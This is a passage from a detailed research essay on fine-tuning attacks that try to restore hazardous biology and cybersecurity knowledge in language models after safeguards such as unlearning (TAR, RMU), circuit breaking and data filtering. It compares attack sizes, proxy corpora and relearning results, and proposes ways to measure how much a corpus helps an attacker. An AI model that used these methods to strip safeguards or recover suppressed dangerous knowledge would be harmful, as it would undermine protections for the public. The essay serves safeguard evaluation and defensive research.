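They report 10,000 steps, about 7% more. They may have rounded up, or some passages may have been shorter than the limit. They also report 80,000 distinct examples. Two passes through these in batches of 16 take exactly 10,000 steps, and the average example would then have about 1,900 tokens. Both explanations are innocent, and the difference is too small to affect the finding.

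Tamirisa and colleagues used the same corpus for the held-out attacks on TAR. They cut it into 598,933 passages of at most 256 tokens, so its total length was at most

598,933 × 256 ≈ 153.3 million tokens

The total of 153.3 million tokens is within 1% of the 152.5 million in the other paper. The match is partly luck, because the models had different tokenizers and 153.3 million is an upper limit. But the passages averaged about 188 words, usually around 250 tokens, so most of them must have been close to full length.

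The match is good evidence that both teams used all or nearly all of the corpus. A TAR figure of 50 million, for example, would have suggested that one team used only part of the text. CAIS updated its listing for the set in May 2025, between the two papers, but the match suggests that any changes made before O'Brien and colleagues downloaded the text barely changed its size. If each paper had included a hash, readers could have checked whether the files were identical.

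The numbers also show how differently the two teams used the text. A standard TAR attack has 500 steps with 64 passages each, or

500 × 64 × 256 ≈ 8.2 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the whole WMDP biology forget set twice, which is some 37 times as much text as the held-out TAR attacks used. Those attacks made one pass through about a twentieth of the set. Both papers could truthfully report that a safeguard had faced fine-tuning on the WMDP biology forget set.

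How much larger one attack is than another also depends on the unit. Compared with the standard TAR attack, the attack by O'Brien and colleagues had 20 times as many steps and five times as many passages, but 37 times as many tokens. Tokens are probably the best of these measures of the amount of text, but a token count doesn't show how long each passage is. A 256-token passage is often a single paragraph, while a 2,048-token passage can hold several pages of a paper, so a model can learn how a method relates to its results.

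### Comparing earlier attacks

O'Brien and colleagues tried to compare their attack with every earlier one they knew of that used fine-tuning to bring out dual-use biology knowledge in models with at least a billion parameters. Besides the tests by Che, Qi and Tamirisa and their colleagues, they included attacks by Deeb and Roger and by teams led by Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Łucki, Qian and Muhamed. For each study they listed the largest number of examples, batch size and number of steps. The last column below is calculated as steps times batch size, divided by examples.

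| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Passes through the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 10 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
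| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 8 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 10 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 2 |

Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but used far less text, because each step had only one example. Most of the results are whole numbers or very close to them, which suggests that the figures in a row usually describe a single run. If the maximums in a row came from different experiments, the last column would mean little.

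A fuller description would help readers interpret some entries. Muhamed and colleagues used 1,273 examples, the same as the number of biology questions in WMDP, and appear to have gone through them ten times. The match may be a coincidence, but if they trained the model on the test questions, a high score afterwards could come from memorized answers and would be weak evidence that the model had recovered wider knowledge. The comparison has no column for the source of the text, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

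The entry for Tamirisa and colleagues is probably wrong. It lists 54,258 examples, which matches the size of the Camel set, but they used that set only for the simulated attacks during TAR's training. Their standard test attacks could use at most 32,000 different passages, and the attacks with larger batches repeated a set of only 7,558. O'Brien and colleagues would still have the largest attack if the entry were corrected. But careful researchers probably took the wrong number from a detailed appendix, so papers should state the size of each attack in one place.

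The comparison also leaves out passage length, so readers can't calculate the number of tokens from it. It omits a major study by Wallace and colleagues, who attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace's team described extensive fine-tuning but did not report the number of examples, batch size or steps. Wallace's team did report the number of cybersecurity challenges, 264, so the gap mainly concerns biology.

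A description would have helped here. OpenAI had safety reasons not to publish its biology data, but those reasons hardly apply to the amount of data. With a token count, outsiders could have judged whether the attack was closer in size to the TAR tests or to those by O'Brien and colleagues. They could not have judged the data's quality from the count, and competitors might have learned something from it.

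### What counts and hashes leave out

Two collections could match on nearly every item in a description, yet one might be far more useful to an attacker. For example, each could have 24,000 biology papers and 150 million tokens, but one could consist of review articles and the other of detailed laboratory methods. More detailed categories would reveal the difference, but an attacker would also learn more from them about what to look for.

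Even an honest description can be wrong. Tamirisa and colleagues would have described their data as harmless before they discovered forget-set content in Magpie-Align, which they found because they could examine the text.

A cryptographic hash, a type of checksum, has a narrower use, which is to confirm that a file is the same one the hash was made from. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters however large the file is. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and making another file with the same hash is impractical.

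If a developer publishes a hash of the corpus before running the attack, anyone who later receives the corpus can confirm that the developer didn't change the text after seeing the result. But a developer could publish hashes for five corpora and report only the attack that failed. To prevent this, the developer would have to say in advance how many attacks it planned and report them all.

A hash can show that two files are identical, but it doesn't provide the file, so it is of little use to people who will never receive it. It also can't measure how similar two files are, because removing a blank line changes the hash as completely as replacing every paper. Testers therefore need to hash the exact file they trained on, after any cutting and cleaning, and record the random seed if the attack used only part of that file.

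Publishing a separate hash for every document in a collection of public papers would be a mistake, even though it would make corpora easier to compare. An attacker could identify the selected papers by hashing millions of papers and checking for matches. Differences in formatting would make the search harder but might not prevent it. A single hash for the whole corpus avoids this problem.

### Harmless substitutes

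A proxy corpus lets anyone run an attack, which a description doesn't. The closest substitute for hazardous biology is ordinary biology, such as the cell biology passages used with TAR. Even loosely related training may bring back knowledge that a safeguard has hidden but not removed, so testers can use ordinary biology to check whether the model still has that knowledge.

The text may not have to be about biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when the model processes hazardous text. Models trained on filtered data did not recover hazardous knowledge. WikiText is therefore enough to expose the weakness of circuit breaking but too mild to test filtered models.

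Li and colleagues may have seen the same effect when fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity score, but their account is inconsistent. In the first version of the paper, the text says they used the cybersecurity retain set, which is about ordinary computing, while a chart's caption says they used the forget set. If the text is right, harmless material was enough to undo the safeguard. Otherwise, the experiment didn't test a harmless substitute. A hash of the training file would let anyone with both public sets check which one was used.

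Researchers can also run the whole experiment on a harmless subject. For example, they could remove a model's knowledge of economics and publish everything needed to attack the safeguard. Li and colleagues tested unlearning on Zephyr-7B with their economics, law and physics datasets, using CUT, the predecessor of RMU.

| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Score on a related subject | Overall score |
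|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% to 22.2% | Mathematics: 34.6% to 33.5% | 58.6% to 56.6% |
| Law | 56.7% to 22.9% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% to 32.4% | 58.6% to 50.8% |
| Economics | 60.2% to 29.0% | Econometrics: 45.6% to 36.8% | 58.6% to 56.1% |

The same method did little damage to mathematics but severe damage to jurisprudence. This must be partly because jurisprudence is much closer to law than mathematics is to physics. Even so, a developer who had practiced only on physics might have expected the method to be more precise than it was. These tests measured side effects, not resistance to fine-tuning attacks, but that resistance could also vary between subjects.

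The way researchers prepare a substitute can also change what it tests. Li and colleagues removed most of the equations and exercises from their textbooks. Physics without equations is probably easier to publish as clean text, but it omits much of what a physicist has to know. A biology substitute without laboratory methods would have a similar gap, and an attacker may want exactly those methods.

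Invented facts would give testers more control, because the facts would appear nowhere else and testers would know exactly what a model had learned and when. They could write articles about an imaginary organism, train a model on them, install a safeguard, and then attack the safeguard by fine-tuning the model on half of the facts. They would then test the model on the other half. If its score rose well above that of a model that had never seen those facts, the attack must have restored hidden knowledge, because the attack text did not contain the answers.

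Li and colleagues cite a test of this type, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). They chose real knowledge for WMDP because earlier methods for removing narrower material had not been shown to work on dangerous science. A model learns real biology from a vast number of connected documents. A few invented articles added at the end of training may be much easier to remove or restore, so success with an imaginary organism is weak evidence about a real one.

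Synthetic versions of hazardous papers might come closer to the original. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology forget set in two ways. One version replaced advanced facts with false ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. The other kept the subject of each paragraph but filled the text with school-level cell biology, and was often nonsensical. They added this text late in training to test whether teaching a model false information would strengthen a safeguard, not to find a substitute attack corpus.

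The method largely failed. Some models learned a little more slowly during fine-tuning attacks, as measured by the multiple-choice test, but false text often raised a filtered model's score on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false text made the models more familiar with biological language and therefore better at guessing. A model can score 46% on this test just by always choosing the longest answer.

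When testers attack a safeguard with synthetic text, the model's score might rise even though the model has learned nothing dangerous, which would make the safeguard look weaker than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by using questions that are hard to guess and by running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Experts would also need to check the rewritten text before it is published, because the model that rewrites it could leave in some true and hazardous details.

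### The 122 withheld questions

The best evidence that a safer substitute can work comes from test questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and compared scores on them with scores on the public ones, testing Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT.

Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%. Zephyr-7B's score on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%, so the unlearning had not simply ruined the models. Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the public questions are a good proxy for the more dangerous private ones.

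The comparison covers only two models and one unlearning method. With 122 questions, chance can move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences between the two sets. The same project produced both sets, which makes agreement more likely than it would be for questions from an unrelated group.

CUT may also have made the agreement easier to achieve because it removes knowledge broadly. Zephyr-7B's score on general virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, about the level of guessing. A method that removes most knowledge of virology will remove the answers to both public and private questions. A more precise method might remove what the public questions cover but leave some of the more dangerous knowledge.

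The result is weaker evidence about corpora, because a model can get the same score on two sets of questions even if the papers behind them would teach it very different things. Li and colleagues also did not compare the private and public scores after a fine-tuning attack. The WMDP biology papers include sources for the public questions, so training on them might raise the public score more than the private one.

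A similar comparison for corpora would require attacking several safeguards twice, once with the gated text and once with the proposed substitute, with the same number of tokens and the same settings. If the substitute broke the same safeguards and recovered about as much knowledge, testers could use it with more confidence on similar safeguards. The holder of the gated text could run this comparison once and publish the scores alongside the substitute, without releasing any of the original papers.

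## How much would a published corpus help an attacker?

A harmless substitute is only worthwhile if the original text would give an attacker real help. A corpus could provide facts that are hard to find elsewhere, save the attacker the work of picking useful documents out of a huge literature, or serve as training data that restores an ability the model's developer has suppressed.

The WMDP biology papers contain no secret facts, but they could still help an attacker because someone has already selected them and they can be used to train a model. An unpublished laboratory result might reveal a dangerous fact and still be nearly useless for training, because a model learns little from a single page.

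A published corpus saves an attacker only the time and money that the easiest equally good alternative would take. The amount its makers spent on it is therefore a poor guide to its value to an attacker. A collection that took experts a year to assemble adds little if an amateur can put together an equally good one in a week.

Attackers can also put hazardous text in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP biology papers and gave each model the relevant abstract with the question. Their filtered models did well, although they had learned little hazardous biology in training. Circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles a model's activations, prevented this, but no defense worked when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. A published corpus could therefore supply facts to a model that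 had never learned the subject. But as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can search for the right passage can also read it, so the model may not add much.

### Is data the attacker's bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good data may become an attacker's main obstacle. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which their filtered models withstood, are not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, software and skill to run thousands.

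The computing for an attack is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes someone who already has the text close to 10 chip-hours, which cost about $50.

The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good attack text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. They add that WMDP is a fairly harmless proxy, and that dangerous text might be much harder to assemble.

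The $200,000 covers far more than the biology papers. It comes to about $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release, a modest price for a question that one specialist writes and at least two others check. The questions could therefore account for nearly all of the money, and the biology corpus for only a small part. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a corpus relates to its effect in an attack.

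Data can cost more than computing, but that cost is a barrier to others only until someone publishes the data. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. AlphaFold's developers didn't have to pay the $12 billion, because the collection is public.

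*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is less confident that training data is the bottleneck, although five of *Deep Ignorance*'s ten authors also worked on it. It reports that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether the need for training data is a meaningful obstacle. It also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so the necessary skill and computing power are evidently widespread. That doesn't settle whether data is an obstacle in biology, because an attacker needs almost no specialist text to stop a model from refusing.

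### What attackers can do with public data

The WMDP papers are already public, so the dispute is about how hard it would be for an attacker to select them without help. Studies of biological models offer some evidence on this.

The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on public sequences of viruses that infect humans, and it regained some ability to make predictions about such viruses. It did slightly better than chance on a prediction task about a virus that was not in any of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that filtering Evo 2's data did not withstand fine-tuning.

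The practical gain was small. A specialized public tool did much better on the task with the unseen virus. On the viruses that Black and colleagues held back for testing, the improvement over a control model they had trained on viruses that infect bacteria could have been due to chance. They did not test whether the model could design new sequences. They also could not say how much of the lost ability had come back, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

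Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, some on a full dataset and others on one without viral proteins, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed data. This restored almost all of the lost performance, and fine-tuning even the largest model cost less than $80 in computing. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, an omission they consider reasonable because most of the relevant data is public.

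When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the damage was mostly limited to those families, so a model seems to need data on a particular family to do well on it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control data that isn't public yet. But harmless data also restored part of the ability. After training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model had closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

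All of this concerns sequences, which public databases already sort by organism. It takes more judgment to choose the scientific papers that would best teach a language model a dangerous skill, so withholding a selection of papers may hinder an attacker more than withholding a selection of genomes.

### Has AI made selection cheap?

Black and colleagues withheld their selection of viruses. In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked a coding agent to repeat their study. Over a weekend the agent gathered a similar dataset from public sources and retrained Evo 2 for about $760. Black, who worked on both studies, confirmed that the data was as described. Withholding the selection would have delayed Lukosiute by a weekend at most.

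Lukosiute had some advantages, including engineering experience and another team's published code, which Black and colleagues did not have. The model's improvement on viruses outside its training data could again have been due to chance. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from the retrained model is low because better public models exist. They still suspect that a lack of data strongly limits more dangerous abilities, though they say they are uncertain.

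For text, the closest evidence comes from unlearning research. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, write textbook-style forget sets with almost no human work. They compared these with the WMDP sets and several others, using two language models and three unlearning methods. Their score rises when a model loses hazardous knowledge and falls when it loses general ability. The table gives the average of their six results in each field.

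| Forget set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP set | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Textbook written by a model | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Passages a model picked from general training text | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Short lists of facts written by a model | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| TAR contest write-ups | Not applicable | 4.3 |

In biology, the WMDP set beat the textbook in five of the six comparisons, so expert selection helped. Passages that a model picked out of general text did worse than both, which suggests that a cheap model could not yet do the selection well. In cybersecurity, the textbook's small lead comes from a single comparison in which the WMDP set did very badly. Without that comparison, the two are about equal.

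Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, went further by generating the forget set with the same model that would undergo unlearning, also with almost no human effort. In cybersecurity, the WMDP set was closer to the subject than the generated text, probably because the model had learned less about that field.

These studies can't show how well model-written text would work in an attack. A forget set only has to resemble hazardous writing closely enough for training to disrupt the model's knowledge. But text used to attack a filtered model has to contain correct facts the model never learned, which a convincing textbook full of errors would not supply. Rough text may be enough to attack an unlearned model, because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

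Attackers also have less reason to train on model-written text as it improves. A model that can write an accurate textbook on a dangerous subject can also answer questions about it, so an attacker with unrestricted use of the model could ask it directly. The text would be more useful if it came from a closed model whose provider might cut the attacker off, because the attacker could fine-tune an open-weight model on it to get a private copy of the knowledge.

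GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and newer models can probably write better text for less money, so the cost of replacing a corpus of published material is likely to keep falling. Newer models can't write up experiments that nobody has published, so a corpus containing unpublished results would stay useful to an attacker for longer.

### Biology, cybersecurity and chemistry

A published corpus would probably add least in cybersecurity, where much text on attacks is already public and a model can write a forget set about as good as the official one. More text also may not fix whatever limits a model. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss better at hacking, they fine-tuned it on successful solutions to contest puzzles, the closest their study came to training on an attack corpus. Neither this nor two other methods they added raised its scores by more than four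 percentage points.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, gave up too early and mishandled its tools. It had a web browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. A corpus of hacking documents would not have fixed these problems. But the result comes from one model released in 2025, and nobody had removed its security knowledge. If a developer had removed it, a corpus might restore it, but so might a lot of other public text.

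The case for caution is stronger in biology, where the possible harm is greater, expert selections are rarer, and the WMDP set did better than the model-written alternatives. Even so, most of Wallace and colleagues' improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little in the short term by training gpt-oss on more biology.

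That reasoning is weaker for a model whose training data has been filtered to remove most hazardous biology. Halving some datasets leaves many other documents from which a model can learn the same facts. A thorough filter removes far more of them, so a published corpus would be more useful to an attacker trying to restore the missing knowledge.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for chemistry, and outsiders know too little about TAR's private corpus to judge whether it would be hard to replace.

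### What the laboratory trial measured

A model's higher test score matters only if the model can help someone do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI gives novices that kind of help. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

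Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), though the AI group got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

This trial tested the effect of commercial models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so it doesn't show that publishing a corpus is safe. Nobody fine-tuned the models or gave participants a selected collection of papers, and both groups could search the web. The trial also had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues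 caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and their users are improving.

The trial suggests that novices need more than written information. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment. A text corpus, like a chatbot, would lack such demonstrations. People who already have laboratory skills might find the corpus more useful.

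AI made a much bigger difference when the work could be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study did not test a corpus either, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If ordinary models already provide such information, an attacker has less reason to retrain a model on a published corpus.

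### How to measure the uplift

A direct test would compare the corpus with what an attacker could put together without it. For a budget *b*, the uplift is

uplift(*b*) = score after training on the corpus − score after training on the best text *b* can buy

The organizers could give several teams budgets of $100, $1,000 or $10,000, with internet access and current AI tools, and ask each team to gather its own text. A custodian would then fine-tune identical copies of a filtered model on each collection and on the gated corpus, using the same settings and number of tokens. If the $1,000 collections were as effective as the gated corpus, publishing the corpus would save an attacker about $1,000. If even the $10,000 collections were much less effective, selecting the text would be a real barrier for attackers.

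Two more tests would distinguish the ways a corpus can help. The custodian could fine-tune one copy of the model on ordinary biology to see how much of the gain depends on hazardous text. Another copy could search the corpus without being fine-tuned. If it scored as well as the fine-tuned copies, the corpus would help mainly as a source of facts.

The test would need many new questions. The WMDP papers include sources for the existing ones, which would give them an unfair advantage. The shortcut-resistant version of the WMDP biology test has 868 questions, and at that length a difference of less than about five points between two attacks could be due to chance. Computing for twenty attacks at $50 each would cost $1,000, so nearly all of the money would go to the teams and the question writers.

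The experiment would be risky in biology because it would create new hazardous collections and show which cheap ones work. The organizers should therefore start with a harmless technical subject and a model whose training data was filtered to exclude it. If they went on to biology, the custodian would have to keep the teams' text and the attacked models in a secure environment and delete them afterwards. The custodian would also have to publish the scores for each budget without explaining how the teams found their material. Maiwald and colleagues similarly published their results and training settings but withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. Righetti and colleagues sent a draft to AI companies and government institutes before publishing and offered to delay publication.

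SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, are the most obvious candidates to run the experiment. SecureBio already distributes the WMDP papers, and staff from both organizations worked on the protein study. But SecureBio has a stake in the answer because it chose to gate the papers. An outside group could write the questions and register the analysis in advance, as Hong and colleagues did for their trial. Hong and colleagues also had a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security decide whether the results were safe to publish. Someone would have to repeat the experiment every year or so, because a job that costs $10,000 with one generation of AI agents may cost only $100 with the next.

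## Does the exact text change the verdict on a safeguard?

A corpus that would help an attacker might still be worth sharing if nobody could test safeguards properly without it. But if harmless or public text leads to the same verdict, testers have little reason to ask for anything more dangerous. Whether the exact text matters depends on the safeguard, because text that breaks one may have no effect on another.

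### TAR in three fields

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using nearly the same attacks but different text in each field. Their post-attack scores are averages over all the attacks in a field.

| Field | No safeguard | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Attacks with held-out hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 2 of 26 |
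| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 0 of 24 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 0 of 24 |

After a correction for guessing, the unprotected model could answer about 61% of the biology questions, 30% of the chemistry questions and 29% of the cybersecurity questions. After the attacks, the models with TAR could answer about 14%, 3% and 5% respectively. By these figures, TAR did best in chemistry, where guessing alone could have produced the attacked model's score.

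The chemistry and cybersecurity tests were easier to pass because every attack used either harmless text or the forget set already used in TAR's training. These results support only the claim that TAR resists training on familiar text, and an attacker would have no reason to use the same text as the developer.

The biology test did include unfamiliar hazardous text, but in only two of its 26 attacks, which have little effect on the average. If both had restored the score to 70.5%, the average would still have been the reported 35.2% as long as the other 24 averaged 32.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues plot the attacks separately and report that TAR resisted the held-out text, but the average alone does not show this.

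One kind of attack trains the model on harmless text and on the forget set in separate stages. Against an early version of TAR, two such attacks raised the hazardous biology score to 58.7% on average. Tamirisa and colleagues then added short versions of the attack to TAR's training, and the score after the full attacks fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two staged attacks account for only about two points of that drop, so the added training must also have helped against other attacks. Knowing which texts the testers used would not have been enough to predict the early version's result, because the order of the texts mattered too.

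Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR's refusal safeguard with one collection of harmful answers and attacked it with another, so all the attack text was held out. After the attack, prompts designed to trick the model into complying worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the unprotected model. This benefit is much smaller than in any of the three knowledge tests. The unfamiliar text may not be the reason, since refusal may be harder to protect than ignorance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that TAR's success in chemistry would carry over to a new chemistry corpus.

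A low score after an attack can also mean that the attack ruined the model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR kept the hazardous score low, the model's general knowledge was also low afterwards. That is acceptable if it affects only an attacker, but an honest user whose training data happened to include forget-set text could also end up with a broken model. Training the chemistry-protected model on economics text did no such damage. It raised the model's economics score from 58.6% to 62.8% and left its hazardous chemistry score at 27.5%.

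### Filtering and circuit breaking under two texts

*Deep Ignorance* provides a cleaner comparison because O'Brien and colleagues attacked the same models with hazardous and harmless text under identical settings. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic and instructional material. They stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology test, so the models are weak by commercial standards.

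Both filters used 6,178 of the technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 of the WMDP biology papers. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. The weak filter did the same in the first phase of training, but in the second phase it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. In a trial on labeled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

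The table gives the scores before any attack, on the shortcut-resistant biology questions, the fill-in-the-blank version and the general knowledge exam.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, fill in the blank | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the fill-in-the-blank questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. To check whether the filtered models scored lower just because they had less exposure to exams, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. Both models gained about two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap remained.

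For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with extra training against disturbances to the model's activations. Before the attacks, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the fill-in-the-blank questions. A developer with only those scores might reasonably have chosen circuit breaking, which doesn't require training a model from scratch.

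O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the gated WMDP papers four times, twice changing all the parameters and twice training a small add-on. They repeated the attack with WikiText. Circuit breaking failed with either text, while filtering held up against both. Mixing WikiText into the hazardous papers did not make the attack stronger. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores after the attacks but don't list them, so it is clearer which defense did better than exactly how much better it did.

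The verdict on filtering was the same with both texts, but training on some 24,000 relevant papers provided much stronger evidence for it. WikiText is too mild to test a filtered model, while it was much less obvious that a filtered model would still do badly after two passes through the papers.

O'Brien and colleagues drew the filter's terms from the WMDP papers, so the papers were not a held-out corpus. This is less of a problem than it would be for TAR, which trains a model against attacks that use particular text. A filter only keeps similar documents out of the training data and does nothing to make the model resist them later. The papers should even be an unusually strong attack, since they include sources for the test questions. But the filter may have missed hazardous subjects that the papers don't cover, and neither the attack nor the questions would reveal this. A held-out corpus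 on other subjects, with its own questions, could reveal such gaps.

Filtering failed when the attacker put the missing information in the prompt, and even filtered models with circuit breaking failed once O'Brien and colleagues combined this attack with fine-tuning. To find this weakness, a tester needs documents that contain the answers, but may not need a hazardous corpus for the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on WikiText alone had disabled circuit breaking, so WikiText for the fine-tuning and a set of public abstracts for the prompt might have been enough.

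### Why some harmless text works

Training on WikiText may not expose every weak safeguard, because researchers sometimes use the same text to install safeguards. For example, *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used it as the retain set to study unlearning methods that work like RMU. These methods train the model to process the retain set as it did before, so further training on that text may change the model little.

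A tester who tried only WikiText might therefore pass a safeguard that other harmless text could undo. The general biology papers that Li and colleagues released openly would be an easy second text to try.

The format of the text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a finding from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of it. BLUR's comparison trained on each text for one full pass, so larger collections received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared, including on WMDP. In a test on forgotten Harry Potter knowledge, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the character.

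They then used TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors, to separate topic from format. They made a model forget ten authors and tested whether it could give each author's full name. One attack used other questions about the same ten authors, and the other used questions asking for the full names of different authors. The full-name questions restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one case, the questions about the ten forgotten authors restored no names, even though a sample question and its answer both contain the author's full name.

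Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't tie its forgetting to one kind of sentence. The lesson for testers is to vary the format of the attack text as well as its subject. A hazardous research paper may be a poor attack text if the safeguard depends on how a question is worded. The effect may be weaker in real biology, though, because scientific papers vary much more than TOFU's questions, which follow a few rigid patterns.

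Two texts with the same subject and number of tokens can lead to different verdicts on a safeguard if one consists of articles and the other of questions and answers. A developer who publishes a harmless substitute for an attack corpus should therefore keep the original's format, and testers should also try other formats.

### Recovered knowledge or new lessons?

When an attack succeeds, the model may have recovered knowledge it once had or learned the answers from the attack text. To tell which, testers need to know how many of the answers the text contains.

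In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap between the WMDP forget sets and the correct answers to the test questions. They searched the matching forget set for words of at least seven letters from each answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

Many of these matches mean little. Hu and colleagues read the first five matches in cybersecurity and found only one where the text was relevant to the answer. In another, a question about memory addresses matched a passage about the hardware addresses of network devices. They estimate that the forget set covers the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, but five examples are too few to be confident in that figure. Even if the five were a random sample, with one genuine match among them the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third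 of the questions. Hu and colleagues did not check the biology matches in the same way, and many of those may also be accidental. Searching for words can also miss overlap, since a passage may explain an idea without using the words in the answer.

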